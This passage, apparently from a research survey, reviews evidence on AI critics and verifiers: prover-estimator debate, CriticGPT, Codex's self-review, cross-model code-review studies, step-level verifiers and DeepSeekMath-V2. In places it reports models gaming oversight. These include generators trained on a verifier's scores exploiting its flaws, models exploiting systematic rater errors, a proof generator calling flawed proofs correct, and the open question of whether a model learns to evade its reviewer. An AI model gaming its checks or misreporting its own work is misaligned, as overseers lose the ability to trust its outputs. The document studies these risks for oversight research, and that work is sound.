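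In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) still examine only part of an argument but change who has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

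In the factoring example, Alice claims that neither range contains a factor. Bob might give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong in a particular direction, which she cannot do reliably without knowing where the factor is. An obscure argument therefore counts against her in this protocol, whereas in ordinary critique it helps its author, because an answer stands unless the critic finds its flaw.

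Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not greatly affect the conclusion. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is unstable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. An argument from many overlapping software tests is more stable, because doubt about any one test matters little.

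The protocol therefore protects the overseer from obfuscated arguments, but only by rejecting some true answers as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it cannot distinguish true answers from false ones when the argument is unstable. Its usefulness depends on how often a true answer has a stable argument that the model can find, and the theorems do not establish how often this happens.

The paper's history offers some evidence for both sides. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which shows that expert authors can miss a flaw. But once three of the paper's eventual authors had found the error, a footnote was enough to describe it.

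### Outputs that people cannot evaluate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people could judge the most important outputs at all. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than people in the field where they use it. He argues that people cannot tell by inspecting its plans whether the consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that people do not fully understand. He adds that if people could foresee all the effects of a plan, the system that produced it would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

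Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the cooling depends on laws of physics that nobody knew then. A critic could describe every part accurately, and the reader still might not be able to predict what the machine does.

He adds that human raters make systematic errors. A model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce those errors, including by predicting high scores for outputs that exploit them. The same could happen to a critic trained on human ratings of its critiques.

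The objection is strongest for plans whose value depends on all their effects. It is much weaker for a claim that a program crashes on a certain input, since an overseer can test that without understanding the rest of the program. Yudkowsky's conclusion is also about systems powerful enough to change the course of history, and he supports it with an argument rather than measurements. But the optimists hope to use critique for alignment research, which is much closer to his cases than to testing whether a program crashes.

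Saunders and colleagues accept a more modest version of the objection. Under the heading "Evaluation is not always easier than generation", they acknowledge that for some tasks there may be no form of assistance that is easier to evaluate than the task itself. For example, asking how to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. They also note that a model may be unable to put a problem into words. Their own summarisation task took people at most about ten minutes, so success there may not carry over to work that people find hard to judge.

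### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that checking is easier than generating on some tasks and harder on others. They also agree that a demonstrable flaw is useful evidence, and that a critic's failure to find one is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Outside help can make checking easier without making it trivial. Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is naming a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous players would help a checker but many answers would still take some work to confirm.

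The disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

1. **Which tasks are easier to check than to do?** Christiano expects this of research and development in virtually every field. Wentworth thinks that serious flaws often go unnoticed, and that alignment research would be no exception.
2. **Does a model overlook its own errors?** The answer depends largely on how many of its errors come from confident false beliefs, as opposed to random slips or failures of search.
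3. **Does the gap last as models improve?** A more capable critic should find more flaws, but a more capable generator may leave only the flaws that are hardest to find.
4. **Is a human overseer better off?** The critic has to find errors that the person would miss, and the person has to tell its correct objections from its mistaken ones.

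## Critics fine-tuned from the model they criticise

Some researchers take a position between the optimists and the sceptics. They think a model's weights often contain enough knowledge to expose its errors, but that the model needs training to report them reliably.

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, found a model whose verdict did not reflect what it knew. They had eleven models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, which divides whole numbers differently. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a program that keeps the same division sign still runs but returns different results. In a separate call, each model judged whether its own program behaved like the original. One model correctly described the difference between the versions, noted that the new program used the same sign, and concluded that the behaviour was unchanged. It had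 given its yes-or-no verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict.

If the middle position is right, a fine-tuned critic should find more errors than the same model does when it is only prompted to look for them. The improvement should also extend to errors the model makes in ordinary use. However, better performance after training does not prove that the model already had the knowledge, because the training examples may have taught it something new.

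### One model in both roles

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of a critic that shares the generator's weights. Their main task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model writes up to a paragraph about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They collected more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles, and built up the training data in rounds:

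1. Contractors wrote summaries, and the team trained a model to imitate them.
2. Contractors marked that model's summaries as flawed or not, described the flaws and wrote improved versions.
3. Contractors judged whether critiques written by a later model were valid and helpful.

After each round, the team trained a new model on everything collected so far. The final model could write a summary, estimate the probability that the summary was flawed, write a critique naming a flaw, and estimate whether that critique was helpful. In one of the paper's examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

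The team compared the fine-tuned critic with a model that started from the same pre-trained weights and had been trained to follow instructions in general, but not on this task. They found the general model's critiques surprisingly helpful, though the fine-tuned critic's were helpful more often, and those written by people more often still. The general model could therefore use some of its knowledge to criticise without special training.

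To test whether the critiques helped people, the team asked contractors to list the flaws in summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques that they could adopt with a click. Those with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. This held for summaries written by the model and for both honest and deliberately misleading summaries written by people. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but contractors also found more of the serious ones.

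A contractor who sees eight suggestions might accept some that are wrong. The planted flaws provide a check on this, because contractors also found more of them with help. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged each critique. They considered 71% valid when the contractor had help and 73% without it, so help did not noticeably lower the quality of the critiques. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but the number that were both valid and new rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, a difference that chance could explain.

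The team then compared five models of different capability. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best, but the more capable models still wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries. This held when the team counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw themselves, so the models' ability to criticise improved faster than their flaws became harder to find.

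Saunders and colleagues are cautious about this result. Their training data contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, although they think this had little effect. The trend was less consistent on their artificial tasks, such as addition and 3-SAT, and they say they have no strong reason to believe it is fundamental. They trained their models only to imitate people, and do not know whether the trend would hold if they used reinforcement learning to train both the answers and the critiques.

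### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A critic is most useful if it can explain every flaw that the model can detect. The discriminator–critique gap measures how far a critic falls short of this. Saunders and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question and compared two ways of picking the better one: by the model's own verdict (the discriminator), and by its critiques, once a human judge had confirmed them.

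A program that knew the right answers replaced the human judge on the artificial tasks. In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers are acceptable. Using the discriminator to choose between two answers raises this to 72%, and using critiques raises it to 68%. These are gains of 12 and 8 points over the generator, so the discriminator–critique gap is 4 points. A perfect judge would reach 84%, because both answers are bad 16% of the time.

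Both methods beat random choice on every task, except where a model could not do the task at all. The models could therefore improve on their own answers by checking them, at least after training on labelled flaws.

The discriminator–critique gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, meaning the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw. This is surprising for 3-SAT, where a single unsatisfied clause is a complete explanation. The gap was negative for addition and for a set of multiple-choice questions about a text. As the models became more capable, the gap stayed about the same for summaries, may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, and seems to have grown on the multiple-choice questions. This gives no clear sign that the models' ability to critique was catching up with their ability to discriminate.

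Saunders and colleagues take the positive gap for summaries as a sign that the models knew about flaws they did not put into words. But the discriminator may have used other cues, such as the writing style of a contractor who often wrote poor summaries, without knowing what was wrong with a particular summary.

A negative gap also does not show that a model can explain errors it cannot detect, because the critique method gets help from the judge. If a critic names a digit in a sum that it only suspects is wrong, the judge will discard the criticism if the digit is right, but the discriminator gets no such correction.

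### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train a critic for code instead of summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, which started from the same checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT the paper compares it with. Given a question and an answer containing code, CriticGPT quotes parts of the answer and comments on the problems in each.

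Training and use involved five steps:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Contractors compared several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it invented others, and how good it was overall.
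3. The team trained a reward model, which predicts a rating, on these comparisons.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.
5. When the critic was in use, a search generated 28 partial or complete critiques and picked the one with the best combination of predicted rating and number of passages quoted.

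The weight on the number of passages in step 5 controls a trade-off. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because contractors knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention. They disagreed more about critiques of unaltered code. When the team trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse in automated tests.

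Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the models' advantage mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to reviewers not knowing particular libraries well and to the difficulty of the bugs. ChatGPT, which was prompted to act as a critic but not fine-tuned for it, also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

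The team also tested the critics on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to prompted ChatGPT's in the same share. The second comparison is closer to a test of whether training matters.

That comparison includes the search. Without it, CriticGPT was more cautious and could miss more of the natural problems than ChatGPT did, but ChatGPT had had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT without search found more of the natural problems and raised fewer false ones, so the critic training helped on errors that nobody had planted.

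The best-known result is an estimate by McAleese and colleagues, who measured how the share of inserted bugs that ChatGPT missed fell with model size. Extending this trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT used without search, though they call the estimate naive. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than that, so the estimate fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has. But it applies only to inserted bugs, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on code with such bugs.

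McAleese and colleagues also found that a discriminator can understate what a model knows. They trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A small discriminator–critique gap may therefore reflect a poor discriminator rather than a critic that reports everything the model could detect.

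### People working with the critic

The argument for same-model critique holds only if a person with the critic does better than a person alone. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors CriticGPT's comments to start from. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own.

On natural errors, people using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial objections, but more than the reviews of people working alone. People therefore contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Judges preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

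A further experiment used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had rated flawless.

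The two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers that the critic had flagged. The difference therefore reflects the benefit of directing people to the answers most likely to be flawed as well as the benefit of helping them see the flaw. Some contractors may also have accepted persuasive but mistaken critiques, and there was no answer key to check this against.

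An experiment in which the right answer was known gave a more discouraging result. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without search, made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had drawn many solutions to find one that passed, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Still, the critic didn't help on problems where people found it hard to recognise the right answer, which is when an overseer most needs help.

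### What an inserted bug tests

A critic with the generator's weights can notice a bug that a contractor inserted into a correct line the generator wrote, because it has the same knowledge that produced the original. It lacks this advantage on the generator's own errors, because the generator wrote those lines itself.

A critic that knows the right argument order for a library function can notice when a contractor has swapped the arguments. If the model has learned the wrong order, the critic will accept the model's faulty call and might object if a person corrected it. Catching inserted bugs therefore shows that a critic can use knowledge the model already had, but not that it can catch errors caused by a false belief they share.

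The inserted bugs in CriticGPT's data were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones, partly because contractors had looked for bugs that a critic would miss. Without search, CriticGPT also learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert more realistic errors.

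The natural errors had a different drawback, because a contractor had already caught each of them. An overseer needs a critic for errors that the model makes by itself and people overlook, and neither set was a sample of those. The answers rated flawless came closest, but there was no independent standard for judging whether they were correct.

Song's experiment with 150 planted errors fits this explanation. On code, the model that had written the material scored highest when it reviewed in a new session, with an F1 score of 40.7%, ahead of three models from other developers. Sharing weights with the generator therefore did not obviously make the reviewer worse at finding errors that the generator had not made.

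Results on planted errors can also be a poor guide to whether people find a reviewer useful. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that a model found the planted bugs in all 15 test snippets, though the bugs were fairly easy to spot. When developers at the telecommunications company tried the review tool, four said that it sometimes just explained the code, three said that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said that its reviews were factually wrong.

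### Training on natural mistakes

Newer methods reduce the need for inserted bugs by training the critic on code that a model has written. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the critic comment on a program, which a generator that stays fixed during training then revises. Training rewards critiques that lead to correct revisions, so it needs no human ratings. Repeated rounds of critique and revision improved the pass rate by up to 106% in relative terms, slightly more than doubling it in the best case.

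The critics also helped generators stronger than the one used in training. But this training rewards comments that are useful to a model. A comment that leads a generator to the right code may not give a person reason to believe the old code was wrong, so a human overseer might benefit much less.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) comes closer to the case of a model criticising itself. Its coder and critic are small sets of weights added to the same frozen model. Reinforcement learning keeps improving the coder, and the critic trains on whatever the coder currently writes, so it learns to recognise the mistakes this coder makes. *Critique-Coder* (2025) goes further and trains a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Both methods need a way to establish which programs are right, such as running hidden tests, so they do not directly apply to work that nobody can grade.

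### A reviewer in daily use

In Codex, OpenAI's coding system, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, and is trained for both tasks (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

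This reviewer can search the whole code base and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, these abilities helped the model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. Part of the improvement therefore comes from new evidence, such as a program's output, which could expose a mistake even if the reviewer would have made the same one.

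The team deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0,

where P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the additional cost of a false alarm. Solving for P gives

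P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 5. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If catching it would save only 12 minutes, the threshold is 88%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many minor problems that it has probably identified correctly, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that the code has no minor problems.

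Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on code by people. This shows that same-model review regularly finds things worth changing. The figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, since some of the other 64% of pull requests may contain undetected errors. Authors may also have changed code in response to a wrong comment or ignored a correct one.

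In a separate test, Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known issues the reviewer found with different amounts of reasoning. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used. This supports the claim that finding a fault can take less work than writing the code. But the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known issues in Codex's code than in code written by people, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as it reasoned less.

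This may be because the reviewer shares the generator's blind spots, or because bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. Testing an unrelated reviewer on the same code would help to separate these explanations. The existing test may also overstate the reviewer's success, because its known issues came from comments that an earlier OpenAI review model made and people confirmed. It therefore leaves out errors that both generations of the model miss.

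People also have trouble judging the comments, and a usable one may take considerable work to confirm. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even experienced engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's investigation that it was right.

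She also reported that some developers had begun to treat a review without objections as proof that the code was safe. If they check less carefully as a result, they may miss errors they would otherwise have caught, which could cancel part of the reviewer's benefit. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer has helped overall, but the company gives no figures.

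Training the generator on its own reviewer's approval would also favour flaws that the reviewer misses. OpenAI treats the deployed reviewer as separate from its training checks, where more false alarms are acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues have no direct way to measure whether the model learns to evade its reviewer. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in code written by Codex and by people, and so far consider it similarly effective on both.

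### Models reviewing their own code

Independent tests in 2026 measured how well models find natural errors in their own programs. Most of these tests prompted a general-purpose model to review code, with no training as a critic beyond what its developer had given it.

In the Python study, Reddy and colleagues found 262 converted programs that behaved differently from the original in ways that would not normally raise an error. In 83 of these cases, the model that wrote the program approved it, a false acceptance rate of 32%. The rate ranged from 0% for several models to 100% for one. It did not track how often a model made such errors, and the model that made the most caught all of them.

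A model could reach a false acceptance rate of 0% by rejecting every program, so a low rate is good only if the model also accepts correct programs. The programs were at most ten lines long and most errors involved division, so the average rate may not apply to other code. But the range is a reason not to assume that self-review works for one model because it works for another.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each drafted solutions, and each reviewed both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to submit a final program, which could be the original draft.

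| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

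GPT-5.5 corrected nearly two thirds of its own failed drafts, which is strong evidence that a model can sometimes repair its own errors. If it had ignored the drafts and solved each problem again, it would probably have passed about 72% of the problems, as before. The gain suggests that it used the drafts, although the review prompt may also have led it to reason more carefully. Some fixes may have had little to do with finding bugs. In one case, Opus fixed a GPT-5.5 solution just by removing formatting that kept the grader from reading it.

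Opus gained nothing from reviewing itself. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already caught most of the errors it could find by the time it finished a draft, since it took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write one. Only ten of Opus's drafts failed, and Opus and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of them. Ten drafts are too few to show whether another model finds more of Opus's errors than Opus does. GPT-5.5 did worse overall as a reviewer because it broke more working programs.

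Those broken programs show how much damage false alarms can do when nobody checks the reviewer's changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026), which tested models on correct and buggy programs with three kinds of prompt, warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change, and only then letting it write a new version.

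Models also often miss bugs. In *LLM Code Reviews*, an analysis that has not been peer reviewed, no model found more than about 64% of the confirmed defects in a set of code, and 56.5% of them were each found by only one model. A useful reviewer can therefore still miss a large share of the defects.

One commercial test suggests that models are worse at reviewing their own code than other code. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 1,000 real pull requests, half written by Anthropic's Claude Code and half by OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 found more of the severe bugs in the Claude Code pull requests, and Opus found more of those in the Codex pull requests. A difference in overall skill cannot explain this, because neither model did better on both sets. Each model also tended to miss the types of bug that it introduced most often,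 as one would expect if writer and reviewer share blind spots.

The evidence needs independent confirmation. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells code review and has built a feature that sends code to a different model from the one that wrote it. He identified which model wrote each pull request from traces such as a note crediting Claude Opus 4.7 or the label "[codex]". The "[codex]" label does not give the model version, so some of Codex's code may have come from a model other than GPT-5.5.

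Caridad's records of the models' reasoning also show why a bug may be missing from a review. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock (two processes waiting for each other forever) but left it out of its comments. Codex's standard instructions were to report only problems the author would want to fix. When he added instructions to be thorough, the model reported the deadlock.

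## Verifiers trained on answers known to be right or wrong

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques. When problems have known answers, developers can train a verifier more cheaply. They have the generator attempt each problem many times, label every attempt right or wrong, and train the verifier to predict the label. They then use the verifier for best-of-N selection on new problems.

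The labels come in two kinds. An outcome label covers a whole answer and usually records only whether the final result matches the answer key. Step-level labels, also called process supervision, mark each line of the reasoning as sound or unsound.

### Labelling the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, established the basic recipe at OpenAI. They hired people to write 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, a collection called GSM8K. A problem takes between two and eight steps of simple arithmetic. The recipe has four steps:

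1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the solutions to 7,500 training problems. The team stopped after two passes through the data, because with more training the model's attempts became too similar to give a verifier much to choose from.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label them by their final answers, which gives 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. Train a second model, normally of the same size, to predict the probability that a solution is correct.
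4. Draw 100 solutions to each test problem and return the one with the highest predicted probability.

Adding a verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger, but with few training problems it did not help at all. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifier memorised the right answers to those problems before it learned what sound reasoning looks like.

The generator and verifier were both fine-tuned from GPT-3, so this is same-model critique in that sense. But the verifier's success doesn't seem to depend on having the generator's knowledge. A verifier much smaller than its generator was still effective, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish a given generator's right solutions from its wrong ones.

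Such heuristics can fail when the verifier chooses from more answers. In tests with a smaller model, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

### Labelling each step

An outcome label can also be misleading, because a solution with two mistakes that cancel out reaches the right answer and counts as correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label individual steps instead. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder data set, and fine-tuned the generator and the verifiers from the same base version of GPT-4.

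The step-level verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Twenty steps at 99% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. The low estimate also shows a reader which step to check, whereas an outcome verifier gives only a single score for the whole solution.

Most of the labels went to solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, because these had to contain a step that the verifier misjudged. In a separate experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made the training data about 2.6 times as efficient.

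The step-level verifier solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH by choosing among the generator's solutions. The team also tested it on more than 200 questions from science and mathematics exams published after GPT-4's training data was compiled. With 100 solutions to choose from, it answered 72.9% correctly, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier. Taking the generator's most common answer, which requires no verifier or labels, scored 61.3%. Outcome labels therefore added only 2.5 points over this baseline, while step labels added 11.6.

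The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-level verifier instead of human labellers to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels again worked best. Outcome labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels based only on whether the final answer was correct, because that verifier could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

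Step labels are expensive, so later work looks for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a verifier reason about an answer before predicting whether it is right, and rewards only the prediction. If the outcome depends on whether each step is valid, this should also improve the verifier's judgement of steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) draws its supervision from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

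Step-level verifiers also have limits that cheaper labels would not remove. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these verifiers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on a verifier's scores can learn to exploit the verifier's flaws instead of reasoning better.

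### Reasoning before the verdict

These early verifiers produced a score without writing any reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to review the solution in writing and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability of the word "Yes", averaged over 32 separate reviews.

In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution took 20% off $10 instead of $20, so it gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. A verifier that gave only a number rated this solution 0.999 out of 1. The one that wrote reviews recalculated the price, found that the answer was $8 too low, and gave a score of 0.0015.

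For GSM8K, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the reviews used to train the verifiers. Keeping only the reviews that reached the right verdict did not ensure quality, since a guess is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore let Gemini consult a correct solution while it wrote the reviews, which made the resulting verifiers considerably better. The verifiers themselves never received a reference solution.

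Gemini's solutions were right 73% of the time. This rose to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained as a verifier, chose among them. Gemma is less capable than Gemini, but the trained Gemma models were better verifiers than Gemini was when prompted to judge its own solutions. In this experiment, training a verifier mattered more than using a more capable model or the same model that wrote the solutions.

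### DeepSeekMath-V2

Matching final answers does not work for mathematical proofs, because the reasoning itself needs checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. They describe this as the lack of a generation–verification gap for written proofs and try to create one through training.

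They began with 17,503 competition problems. A model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company where they work, wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier writes an analysis of a proof and then gives its own grade. If its grade is s′ and the expert's is s, reinforcement learning gives it a reward of

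1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaws it describes are imaginary, which would mislead anyone who relied on its analysis. So the mathematicians also graded the analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

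The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The extra training therefore improved the reasons the verifier gave without making it better at telling good proofs from bad ones. However, the meta-verifier also scored the analyses, so part of the rise may come from analyses that fit its biases.

The next step was to train a proof generator, with the verifier's grade as its reward. When the team asked this generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. For a response in the right format, the total is

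R = 0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment),

where s′ is now the generator's grade for its own proof and s is the verifier's. A generator that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect earns nothing. If it admits the proof is worthless and explains the flaws well, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to fix as many flaws as possible and report the rest.

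An assessment counts as honest here if it agrees with the verifier's. If the generator and verifier both miss a flaw, the generator gets full marks for saying the proof is correct.

The two roles also shared weights. In each round of training, the generator started from the verifier's checkpoint, and the next verifier started from a checkpoint that combined both skills. As the generator improved, the verifier often missed the flaws in its proofs on a single attempt. To keep up, the verifier needed labels for these harder proofs, and the team automated the labelling:

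1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority of its judgements decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the same lowest grade, that grade becomes its label. If no analysis reports a real flaw, the label is 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

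This method uses Leike's observation that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Repeating the analysis also helps catch flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. But if the verifier never recognises a flaw, the method will label the proof as correct and train the next verifier to accept it. Automated labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement.

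In the final tests, the finished model both wrote and checked the proofs. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times, writing an analysis each time. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

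When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to criticise its own work, because experts judged the proofs and nobody had planted the errors. But the test included only 24 problems from the IMO, the Putnam and a Chinese olympiad, too few to estimate a false acceptance rate reliably.

### A successor with three checkpoints

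Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built a similar system from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. They dropped the reward for self-assessment and used three versions of the model: the original, a version fine-tuned on written examples, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs.

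They also compared the three versions as verifiers on 300 proofs that the system had written. Each version judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if it got full marks every time. A jury of three models from other developers decided which proofs were right. The published rates imply that about 41% were, and from this we can calculate the share of accepted proofs that were right.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | Right proofs accepted (t) | t − f | Accepted proofs that were right |
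|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.6% | 77.2% | 45.6 points | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 35.8% | 23.4 points | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 4.5% | 30.9% | 26.4 points | 83% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 judgements | 1.1% | 18.7% | 17.6 points | 92% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 69.1% | 43.7 points | 65% |

The trained versions accepted far fewer wrong proofs, but they also rejected most of the right ones. Moshkov and colleagues wanted this strictness, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, while rejecting a right proof only delays the system. When they relaxed the rule to 12 judgements out of 16, the two trained versions together performed much like the unchanged model. Training may therefore have increased the verifiers' strictness more than their ability to tell right proofs from wrong ones.

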